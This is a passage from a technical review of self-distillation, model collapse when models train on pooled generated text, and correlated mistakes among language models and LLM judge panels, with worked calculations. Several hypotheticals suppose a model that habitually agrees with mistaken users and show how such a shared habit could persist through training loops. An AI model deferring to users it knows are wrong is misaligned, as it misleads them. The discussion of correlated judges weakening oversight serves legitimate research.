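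Learners can therefore make some progress from sparse testimony, without a full posterior. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, had already objected to a strong reading of Beppu and Griffiths. If knowledge could never accumulate until people could communicate their beliefs about hypotheses, it would be hard to explain how they acquired that ability. Bryson accepts that communicating such beliefs speeds up accumulation. The blicket experiment supports this intermediate position, though it tested only one small task and one kind of testimony.

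### Whether distillation passes on a posterior

Distilling a teacher's full probabilities partly resembles passing on a posterior, and copying its top answers partly resembles passing on verdicts. This comparison is an inference, since these studies did not train neural networks.

A model's output probabilities are predictions averaged over whatever hypotheses it might be said to hold. Suppose a teacher assigns 50% to agreeing with a user and 50% to correcting one. This could reflect confidence that both responses are equally common, or uncertainty about which one is the rule. A new example should barely change the teacher's probabilities in the first case and change them a lot in the second, but copying the 50% doesn't teach a student which case applies. Training on prompts that already contain some evidence would convey more, because the teacher's probabilities would show how it responds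 to that evidence.

The student's learner bias can also enter in every round, whereas in Beppu and Griffiths' scheme the teacher's posterior replaces the student's prior. With a fixed outside weight *w*, the influence of earlier observations is multiplied by 1 − *w* each round, while a chain that passes on its posterior keeps all the earlier evidence. If *w* is 0.1 and each round brings equally noisy data, the fixed-weight loop ends up about as accurate as an average of 19 rounds of data, however long it runs.

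The right way to combine the beliefs of an ensemble's members depends on whether they share evidence. Suppose three models each start at even odds and reach 19 to 1. If they used separate evidence, multiplying the odds gives the correct answer, 6,859 to 1. If they all read the same text, the correct answer is still 19 to 1, and multiplying counts that text three times. Averaging their probabilities gives 19 to 1 in both cases, which avoids false confidence but discards the extra evidence when the models have it.

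## How repeated self-distillation compounds a learner's bias

Even when a teacher passes on its full probabilities, the student's own bias can enter again in every round. Self-distillation isolates this effect because the teacher and student have the same architecture. In each round, a fresh copy of the model trains on the previous copy's predictions. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave an early theory of this process for regression, where one can calculate what each round does.

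### Shrinkage in ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a function to data while penalising large coefficients. It minimises

(squared error on the labels) + λ × (squared size of the coefficients)

where a larger λ gives a simpler function. One can split the function into separate components, such as a broad trend and finer wiggles. The fit keeps a fraction *s* of each component in the labels:

***s* = *v*/(*v* + λ)**

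Here *v* measures how much the model's input features vary along that component. If λ is 1, a strong component with *v* = 9 has *s* = 0.9, and a weak one with *v* = 1 has *s* = 0.5.

The next round fits the same kind of model to those predictions, so it multiplies each component by *s* again. After ten fits, including the first, the strong component is at 35% of its original size (0.9¹⁰) and the weak one is at 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). If the two were equally large in the labels, the strong one is now 357 times as large as the weak one. A single ridge fit could make it at most nine times as large, whatever the penalty, so raising λ cannot reproduce the effect of repeated self-distillation.

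Whether this helps depends on what the weak component contains. Suppose the strong component is real signal, the weak one is pure noise, and both have size 1 in the labels. The total squared error falls from 0.26 after one fit to 0.10 after two and 0.09 after three, because the noise fades faster than the signal. It then rises, reaching 0.42 after ten.

But *s* depends only on the inputs and the penalty, so the loop removes a weak component equally fast whether or not it is real. Suppose the strong component is a general habit of deferring to users, and the weak one is an exception for users who are wrong, which appears in fewer examples. The exception would nearly vanish while much of the habit remained, and the models would share an error that the original labels did not contain. This is an analogy, since nobody has decomposed a language model's habits in this way. The error would level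 off once the exception had gone, unlike the error in the first section, which grew without limit under the constant push *d*.

In the version that Mobahi and colleagues analysed, each fit has a fixed error tolerance instead of a fixed λ. As the labels shrink, the same tolerance permits a heavier penalty, so *s* falls from round to round and the function eventually becomes exactly zero. In their example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits. When they trained image classifiers over many rounds, test accuracy rose and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. The theory describes such networks only approximately, and is most accurate when they are very wide.

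### Mixing the original labels back in

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, gave the original labels a weight *a* in every round and the previous predictions a weight of 1 − *a*. If *B* is the fraction of a component that survives, then

***B*(next) = *s*[(1 − *a*)*B* + *a*]**

and setting *B*(next) equal to *B* gives the long-run value:

***B* = *sa*/(1 − *s*(1 − *a*))**

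| Weight on original labels | Strong component after ten rounds | Strong component, long run | Weak component after ten rounds | Weak component, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Even a small weight *a* on the original labels prevents total collapse. However, Borup and Andersen proved that repeating the loop forever gives the same answer as a single ridge fit with penalty λ/*a*. With 10% original labels, that penalty is ten times the original. A single fit with the original penalty would have kept 0.9 and 0.5 of the two components. Each round also reuses the same labels, so any mistake in them survives in the same proportion as the truth.

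*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) showed that when the penalty is too heavy, the best weight on the teacher's predictions is negative. For example, suppose a real, noise-free component has a true value of 1 and *s* = 0.5, so the teacher predicts 0.5. A weight of 3 on the label and −2 on the teacher's prediction gives a target of 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, which the student shrinks to the correct value of 1.

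Dang and colleagues also proved that if every round uses the best weight for mixing the teacher's predictions with the labels the teacher trained on, the prediction error never increases. Self-distillation therefore does not inevitably cause decline. But choosing that weight requires an estimate of the prediction error, which they obtain from the true labels. A loop's own output would not be enough to determine whether it should move toward its teacher or away from it.

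### Averaging models that shrink the same components

Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so averaging several sets of labels averages the predictions. If all members of an ensemble have the same *s* for each component, their average has that *s* too. Ten rounds still leave 35% of the strong component and 0.1% of the weak one, whether the ensemble has two members or a thousand. With a label weight of 0.1, the long-run values are still 0.47 and 0.09.

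*Co-advise* (2021), a paper on image classification, argues that teachers with the same architecture share the same biases even if they start from different random weights, so it uses two teachers with different architectures. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020) found that a teacher with a bias suited to the task can pass the benefits of that bias to a student that lacks it.

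The ridge calculation suggests how much this could help. Suppose one member has shrinkage factors of 0.9 and 0.5 for two components, and another has 0.5 and 0.9 for the same two. Their average keeps 0.7 of each component per round, so the components' relative sizes stay the same, but only 2.8% of each remains after ten rounds. Using the member that better preserves each component would keep 35% of both, but this requires knowing which member that is. Different architectures can correct a bias that only some members have, but not a bias towards simpler functions that all of them share.

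### Less varied answers

Most self-distillation methods now common for language models are on-policy, meaning the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The same model fills both roles, but the teacher has extra information in its prompt, such as a correct answer, so the loop is not closed.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained two models on multiple-choice questions in four sciences. For each question, the model wrote eight answers. The teacher received a randomly chosen correct one as a demonstration and scored the student's answers. The comparison was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards answers for scoring better than others to the same question. The figures are averages over the four sciences:

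| Model | Training | Accuracy with one answer | At least one of 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one teacher | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three teachers | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, one teacher | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation, three teachers | 68.7% | 75.3% |

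The self-distilled models did at least as well on the first attempt but gained much less from further attempts, which suggests that they kept trying the same approach. Averaging three teachers did not help. Those teachers were the same model given three different demonstrations, much like ridge learners with the same *s*. The self-distilled Olmo models were an exception in materials science, where they did better on both measures.

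Nicolicioiu and colleagues also derived a formula for what this training aims at. Without the optional penalty for moving away from the original model, an answer's new probability is proportional to

**P(answer) × exp(average of log[P(answer | demonstration)/P(answer)])**

where the average runs over the demonstrations. Suppose a model has two correct methods and uses method A 60% of the time. Let a demonstration of either method multiply the teacher's odds for that method by four. Since 60% of demonstrations show A, the formula raises A's odds by a factor of 4^(0.6 − 0.4), or 1.32, and its share to 66%. If the retrained model then supplies the next teacher and demonstrations, the share rises to 76%, 86%, 95% and 98% over the next four rounds. Ideal reinforcement learning would leave it at 60%, because both methods are correct.

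In this loop, as in ridge regression, what is already strong gains relative to what is weak. But probabilities must add up to one, so the loop concentrates probability on one method instead of shrinking everything to zero. How much the loop shifts a method's probability also depends on how common that method already is, which makes an even split unstable, as it was in Smith's populations.

In a graph path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave the teacher correct demonstrations with several levels of diversity, but the students' paths were equally uniform at every level. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that a self-distilled model, Qwen3-4B, generally gave responses that were more similar to each other than those of a model trained with GRPO. Distilling only the part of each response after its valid opening preserved more variety.

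Self-distillation doesn't always narrow a model's output, though. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking them. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 55.3% with one attempt and from 53.5% to 71.6% with five. The sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, which Zhang and colleagues think removed errors where only one token was right but kept variety where several would work. If so, the effect resembles that of the early ridge rounds, which removed more noise than signal, but they tested only one round.

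### Fewer expressions of doubt

A model can also stop questioning its own reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 mathematics problems and counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". The model used them 182.5 times per answer without the solution and 8.8 times with the full solution in its prompt. Its answers were also about a seventh as long when it had the solution.

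Fine-tuning the model on 800 of its own correct answers lowered its score on AIME 2024, a competition-level mathematics test. The original model scored 54.8%. The score fell to 51.0% after training on answers the model wrote without seeing the solution, and to 20.2% after training on answers it wrote with the solution in view. The second set taught the model to write as confidently as if it had already seen the solution.

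On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The damage was greater when the teacher was updated along with the student, even if the updates were slow. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

Shorter answers alone might have caused the harm, so the researchers also penalised the ten words during GRPO. Performance fell again, though by less than under self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), from the same group, removed the solution from the experiment. Models trained on 800 of their own correct answers, which they had written after being told not to express doubt. Scores on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model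 and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. The test has only 30 problems, so these are drops of two and four problems, but both models did worse.

Less doubt can be harmless. In chemistry, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow chemistry dataset, which has six main question types that all appear in training. Doubt matters more on unfamiliar problems, where a model has to notice that its first approach is failing.

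The remedy from regression only partly carries over to language models. In ridge regression, the original labels preserve every component they contain. A correct solution constrains a language model's final answer but not when the model expresses doubt, so a fault in its reasoning can grow while its answers stay correct. If the members of an ensemble express less doubt, other shared errors might also become harder to remove, because members that rarely reconsider would have fewer chances to catch a mistake. No experiment here tested that possibility.

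### Several rounds with language models

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, ran three cycles of self-distillation on models acting as agents in simulated household tasks. In each cycle, the model attempted tasks and summarised what had happened, and then a copy with the summary in its prompt taught a copy without it. With one existing method, Qwen3-8B's success rate on tasks unlike those in training rose from 57.0% to 66.7% after the first cycle, then fell to 61.7% after the second and 41.4% after the third. The ridge theory predicts this rise and fall, but the cause may be different. Jin and colleagues found that a smaller model became less able to use the summaries, so each cycle began with a worse teacher.

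To remedy this, they concentrated training on the steps where the summary changed the teacher's predictions most. They also kept the student's predictions, when the student had the summary, close to those of the cycle's original teacher. With these changes, the success rates were 70.8%, 73.4% and 78.4%. *LoOPSD* (2026) likewise found that repeated rounds beat a single round when each round built a stronger teacher by looping part of the current model's computation.

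A loop can therefore keep improving for several rounds if it preserves or renews the teacher's advantage over the student. But staying close to an earlier teacher preserves its mistakes along with its skills. In the household tasks, new information came from the simulated environment, which showed whether the agent's actions had worked.

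## Model collapse when several models train on pooled output

Self-distillation loses weak components because the student shrinks them in every round. Models that train on generated text can also lose material by chance, since they train on only a finite sample of what the previous model could write. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy and variety model collapse, and first studied it in single models. Later work on groups of models shows that pooled output need not cause collapse as long as the group keeps receiving real data. But the proofs assume that the real data are right on average, so they don't cover an error that all the data share.

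### Collapse in a single model

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces collapse to three sources of error. Statistical error arises because every sample is finite. Expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. It is a form of learner bias, so it can shift models in the same direction every round, whereas statistical error has no preferred direction.

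Statistical error is enough to cause collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's answers express some unusual view, and each round trains a new model to reproduce exactly the mix of views in 100 answers sampled from the previous model. The chance that the first round's sample contains no example of the view is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and once the view is lost it cannot return. Eventually only one kind of answer is left, and Shumailov and colleagues show that the probability of it being any given answer equals that answer's original share. They also prove that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its spread shrinks to zero while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

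If a model agrees with mistaken users 70% of the time, 70% of such chains end in a model that always agrees and 30% in one that never does. Statistical error makes behaviour more extreme without favouring the bad habit or the good one.

Pooling slows the loss of rare views. If four models each write 100 answers and all of them train on the full 400, the chance of losing a view found in 1% of answers in a given round falls from 37% to 1.8%. The group still ends with one kind of answer, and pooling doesn't change each kind's chance of being the one that survives.

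In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. Perplexity on real test passages rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

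According to Xie and Hu, warning signs of collapse include common tokens becoming more probable, phrases becoming less varied, and performance on rare topics dropping early. A group of models that agreed with mistaken users at a steady rate of 60% might show none of these signs. Xie and Hu distinguish collapse, which always makes a model perform worse, from inheriting traits, which can leave performance intact.

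### Keeping the earlier data

In these experiments, each round's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead added the new output to the earlier data and found that the models no longer collapsed.

A simple linear case shows why. Suppose every dataset is the same size and adds an independent random error *e* to the estimate it yields. The first model trains on real data. The *n*th model trains on *n* datasets, namely the real one and those that its *n* − 1 predecessors wrote. Averaging them gives

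**estimate(*n*) = estimate(*n* − 1) + *e*(*n*)/*n***

so each new error counts for less than the one before. The variance after *n* rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times the variance of a single fit to real data. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each dataset replaces the previous one, the variance is *n* times that of a single fit. As Vu and colleagues note, later work extends the factor of π²/6 to a much broader class of models.

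The bound applies only to random error. If the original data contain an error of 0.5, the first model learns it and every later dataset repeats it, so the error stays at 0.5. A bias in the learner grows instead. If training adds a bias of *d* in every round, the total after *n* rounds is *d* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which increases without limit as *n* grows.

| Rounds | Variance, replacing data | Variance, accumulating data | Bias, replacing data | Bias, accumulating data |
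|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | *d* | *d* |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10*d* | 2.9*d* |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 100*d* | 5.2*d* |
| Long run | no limit | 1.64 | no limit | no limit |

Accumulation greatly slows the growth of the bias but cannot stop it, because the real dataset's share of the total keeps shrinking, to a tenth after ten rounds and a hundredth after a hundred. A fixed share of real data in every round would hold the bias at a finite level, as in the formula for *b* in the first section.

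The difference between random and directional error matters when choosing how models generate training text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated theirs by random sampling and left deterministic generation to future work. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the few most likely continuations at each step. A method that favours likely text adds a push in the same direction every round, much like *d*.

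### Developers who train on each other's text

Web pages now contain the writing of many models, so developers who scrape the web pool their models' output without planning to. Vu and colleagues describe this situation with *K* developers. In each round, every model contributes an equal amount of text to a common pool. Each developer then retrains on that pool, on real public data that everyone uses, and on real private data of its own. The pool has weight α, and the real data share the remaining 1 − α, with a fraction β of it going to the private data. If all the sources covered the same ground, the update for developer *k* would be, apart from sampling noise,

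**model *k* (next) = (1 − α) × [β × private data of *k* + (1 − β) × public data] + α × average of all models**

Training on the pool moves every model's error toward the group's average. Suppose three developers have private data with errors of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3, the public data have an error of 0.3, and α and β are both 0.5. Trained on their own real data alone, the three models would have errors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. With the pool, they settle at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The worst model improves and the best one gets worse, but the average across all three remains 0.3, the error common to all the sources.

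Vu and colleagues study linear regression in which the developers' data may cover different things. Pooling helps most when they do. Suppose a task depends on two numbers, each with a true value of 1. Developer A's data cover only the first number and developer B's only the second. There are no public data, the pool gets half the weight in training, and a model with no evidence about a number starts at 0. A's estimate of the second number rises to 0.5 after one round, 0.63 after two and 0.96 after ten, although A never sees real data about it.

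The theorem that every model's average error tends to zero describes this kind of improvement. In the theorem's setting, "bias" comes from gaps in one developer's data that other developers can fill. The same mechanism also spreads mistakes. If B's data wrongly put the second number at 1.4, both models end up at 1.4. The theorem does not apply when the whole group shares a blind spot. If a third number appears in nobody's data, for example, both models stay at 0 because the pool only repeats their starting guess.

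The variance results resemble those for a single model. Under the theorem's conditions, the random error settles at a finite level if real data keep some weight. If real data have no weight, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a simulation with four developers, small to moderate values of α brought each developer closer to the accuracy it could have reached with everyone's real data. The gain was larger when private data counted for more, since the developers then had more to learn from each other.

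Real developers' data may overlap too much for their gaps and mistakes to be private. Vu and colleagues point out that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and that several also used Wikipedia and collections of books. In the model's terms, a widespread misconception on the web is an error in the public data, and no developer can correct it from the pool.

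They also ran the process on three copies of OPT-350m for 15 generations. The private datasets were science exam questions, school mathematics problems and a second set of science questions. With no pool, one model had a loss of around 3 on another model's subject, compared with around 2 for the model trained on that subject. Giving the pool half the weight reduced the first model's loss to about 2, which is a drop in perplexity from about 20 to 7.

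Some of this gain may have come from real text. The models wrote by completing prompts from the private datasets, so real questions set the topics of their output. Vu and colleagues also report that the models' performance converged, and warn that this could make a bias pervasive. But models with equal losses can still make different mistakes. All three models also started from the same OPT-350m, and the experiment did not track the errors they inherited from it.

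### Who learns from whom

In Vu and colleagues' setup, every developer learns from all the others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, allow any pattern of learning and draw it as a graph, with an arrow from A to B if B trains on A's output. A source with no incoming arrows never changes and counts as stable. It can be a supply of real data or a frozen model (one its developers no longer update).

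In this analysis, a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly larger than that of the same model trained on an equal amount of real data. This happens to any learning model that no chain of arrows connects to a stable source, and to every model that learns from it, directly or through others, but not to the rest.

One of their examples has four learning models and a supply of real data:

- A, B and C train on one another's output.
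- D trains on real data and on C's output.

A, B and C don't train on any real data, so all three collapse. D collapses too, even if most of its training data are real. If 90% of D's data are real and 10% come from C, D inherits a tenth of C's error. C's error grows without limit, so D's does too. Training A on some real data would keep the whole group from collapsing, because B and C would then receive real information through A.

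Wu and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations of a closed pair of models. The pair's squared error grew steadily over 50 rounds. A model that learned from both the pair and a stable branch also got steadily worse, though more slowly.

Adding a single training link between models can also make a stable group collapse. In another example, a frozen model supplies training data to four learning models, one of which also receives real data, and none of them collapses. If the frozen model then starts learning from one of the four, the two form a closed loop that feeds all the others, and all five models collapse. In the simulations, the squared errors in the original group stayed below 5 times what real data would have given. With the added link, they passed 10 times that level within a few rounds, and the largest exceeded 80 times after 50 rounds. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast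 when they trained small image generators on handwritten digits and on photographs.

An ensemble distillation loop without outside data has the same structure as A, B and C. According to the theorem, giving real data to one member is enough to prevent collapse in all of them. But the theorem covers only the long run, not how quickly a shared error would fade. If 16 members each train on the group's average, and only one also gets real data, with a weight of 0.1, the group's average error falls by only 0.6% per round. It takes about 110 rounds to halve, compared with 6.6 when every member gets the real data.

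The difference is more serious when the learner is biased. With the push of 0.02 per round from the first section, the error settles at 3.2 instead of 0.2. A proof that the error cannot grow without limit would not rule this out, because 3.2 is finite.

Wu and colleagues assume away both kinds of shared error. Their real data come from the true population, the random errors average zero, and the models can represent the truth. They count a frozen model as stable because it once trained on such data, but a stable source can be consistently wrong. Suppose model A takes half its data from a correct source and half from model B, while B takes half from A and half from a frozen model with an error of 0.5. A settles at an error of 0.17 and B at 0.33. If the frozen model replaced the correct source, both would settle at 0.5. The graph would show no collapse in either case, since each model's error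 stops growing.

A frozen copy of an earlier model might therefore keep a loop's output fluent and varied while preserving any misalignment the copy had. The theorem can help a developer decide which models need outside data, but someone must separately verify that the data are right about the behaviour in question.

### One dataset divided among several models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran an experiment close to an ensemble distillation loop that pools its members' output. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model and randomly divided one set of Wikipedia text among them without overlap. The total amount of text was the same in every condition, so each of 16 copies received a sixteenth of it.

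In each of the ten rounds, each model trained on its share of the text and then wrote continuations of real passages. The researchers pooled all the continuations, shuffled them and divided them equally among the models for the next round. They measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text that no model had trained on, and averaged the results.

At first, a single model did best because it had the most data, but its perplexity rose quickly over the rounds, as did the perplexity of the group of two. The group of 16 started with a relatively high perplexity and then improved. To compare the groups, Hodel and West averaged each group's perplexity over all the rounds so far. A single model had the lowest average for up to three rounds with OPT-125m and up to two with GPT-2, a model of similar size. Over ten rounds, four models were best with both. When they extended the OPT-125m experiment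 to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

Dividing the data among several models helped more when the models were larger. With OPT and GPT-2 models of about 350 million parameters, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. When trained alone, the larger models began with lower perplexity but collapsed more sharply.

In one variant, Hodel and West replaced 10% of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round. This lowered perplexity, mainly for the single model, which narrowed the differences between the groups. The best number of models still rose with the number of rounds, much as it had without the original text. The larger groups gained less partly because they also had to divide the original text among their models.

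Adding models does not automatically help. Two identical models that both trained on the whole dataset still declined, whereas two models trained on different halves did better than two that shared one half. Pairing OPT with GPT-2 also worked better than pairing either with a copy of itself. A single model given smaller datasets declined in much the same way, which suggests that large groups don't do better simply because each model trains on less text and so changes less per round.

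Their explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, while text from a differently trained model may contain something new. They found some support for this by training fresh copies of the base model on the output of one model and on the output of 16. The results were similar, so the text from the larger group was no better in itself, and its value depended on which model was trained on it. This fits the two-developer example above, in which each model filled a gap in the other's data.

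The experiment provides much less evidence about errors that all the models share. Every member started as an identical copy, so any mistake from pretraining was present in all 16. Dividing the Wikipedia text at random gave the members different passages, but would not lead any of them to correct such a mistake. Only the comparison pairing OPT with GPT-2 used members with different pretraining. Even there, perplexity averages over every token in the test text, so it can improve while a particular mistake persists.

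One finding suggests that the shared starting point affected the outcome. Generated text from the early rounds resembled the base model's pretraining data more closely than later text did. Hodel and West think that training on this early text pulled the models back toward their pretraining and away from the Wikipedia text, which would explain the decline after the first round. Such a pull acts on every member in the same direction, like the common prior in a chain of Bayesian learners, so sharing output among the members would not cancel it.

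The loop was also not fully closed, because the models always continued real passages and the researchers kept the version from each round that did best on a separate set of real text. Both choices brought in outside information, even in the condition with no real training data after the first round. A group of models that also wrote its own prompts and chose its own best versions could decline faster than these models did.

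The three group studies measured overall accuracy, and the improvements they found came from differences in what the members had learned. None of the studies planted the same error in every member and tracked it over the rounds, so falling perplexity is not evidence that a shared misalignment was also fading.

### Variety among released models

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the claims in language models' answers became substantially more varied over three years, although larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Variety should have fallen if released models were converging as they trained on one another's web text. The researchers put questions on 155 topics to 27 models, collected 1.7 million responses and split them into 70 million individual claims.

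This is evidence against the idea that pooled web text is already causing a general collapse. The models' errors may still be correlated, because varied claims can share a bias. On topics specific to one country, the models' answers reflected English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge.

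## How often different language models make the same mistake

Voting and averaging cancel only errors that aren't shared, so the more the models' mistakes overlap, the fewer a group can correct on its own. Researchers have found large overlaps on exam questions, in forecasts and in judgements of other models' answers.

### The limit on what voting can correct

The usual argument for voting rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as Kohli (2026) explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each model independently gets 20% of true-or-false questions wrong, a majority vote of three models is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 is wrong only 0.4% of the time. But if each model is wrong 60% of the time, a majority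 vote of 15 is wrong 79% of the time.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out the limit for correlated errors. They give each model a hidden score on each question:

**score = √*r* × shared part + √(1 − *r*) × private part**

Both parts are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and *r* is the correlation between any two models' scores. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, set so that this happens with probability *e*. In a very large group the private parts cancel, so the majority errs whenever √*r* times the shared part is below the threshold. This gives

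**error of a very large majority = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√*r*)**

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If each model is wrong 20% of the time:

| Correlation *r* | Error of a very large majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |

Turkmen and his co-authors proved that no other way of combining the answers does better under these assumptions. They then estimated *r* for 12 models on medical exam questions. It averaged 0.55, and was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. Their best ensemble had five models and was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with about 17% for the best single model. On film reviews, *r* averaged 0.90.

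This *r* is the correlation between the hidden scores, and the correlation between the errors themselves is lower. For example, when *e* is 0.2, an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that error correlation alone doesn't determine the limit either. Suppose each model has an independent 40% chance of error on half the questions and never errs on the rest. The error correlation is 0.25, and the majority vote of a large ensemble is almost always right. Now suppose all the models fail on 5.9% of questions and each has an independent 15% chance of error on the others. The overall error rate and the correlation are the same, but the majority is wrong on that 5.9%. For a loop, the important measure is how often most of the models are wrong on the same question.

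### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same option 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

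When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, according to the researchers' regression. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points to the rate of agreement.

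In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity rose with capability across 130 models, even though they compared models only with others of similar ability from different developers. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the two models' accuracy, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

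In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may overstate the overlap if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, since a single model trivially agrees with itself. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best model's 0.905.

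Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. For a distillation loop, though, the average model is a fairer comparison than the best one. The vote scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 0.746 and beat 11 of them. Training on the vote could therefore help most of the models while teaching the strongest ones some of the group's mistakes.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The researchers take the 98.4% figure as a sign that the group collectively knows the answers, but it is weak evidence of how much knowledge a better voting rule could recover.

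### Panels of judges

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and then train other models on those judgements. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges with weaker open-weight models. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

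| Panel | Average member | Majority vote | Vote if errors were independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 75% | 84% | 98% | – |
| Kohli's nine judges | 68% | 72% | 94% | 0.39 |
| Five open-weight judges, general answers | 66% | 71% | 78% | 0.20 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, general answers | 92% | 93% | 98% | 0.56 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, safety of answers | 71% | 68% | 80% | 0.60 |

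The accuracy expected if the models made errors independently was simulated for Kohli's panel and calculated for the other panels by applying the jury theorem to the models' average accuracy. Every panel scored below its expected accuracy, and the three frontier models did slightly worse together than separately when judging safety.

A common measure of this loss is the effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 29 of those, whereas a unanimous panel with independent errors would almost never be wrong.

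Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the average error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07 on general answers. But a mixed panel of 11 judges scored 91.5% on those answers, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%, because the weaker judges also made more mistakes. On safety, the mixed panel scored higher, with 71.3% compared to 68.0%. Panels with correlated errors can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

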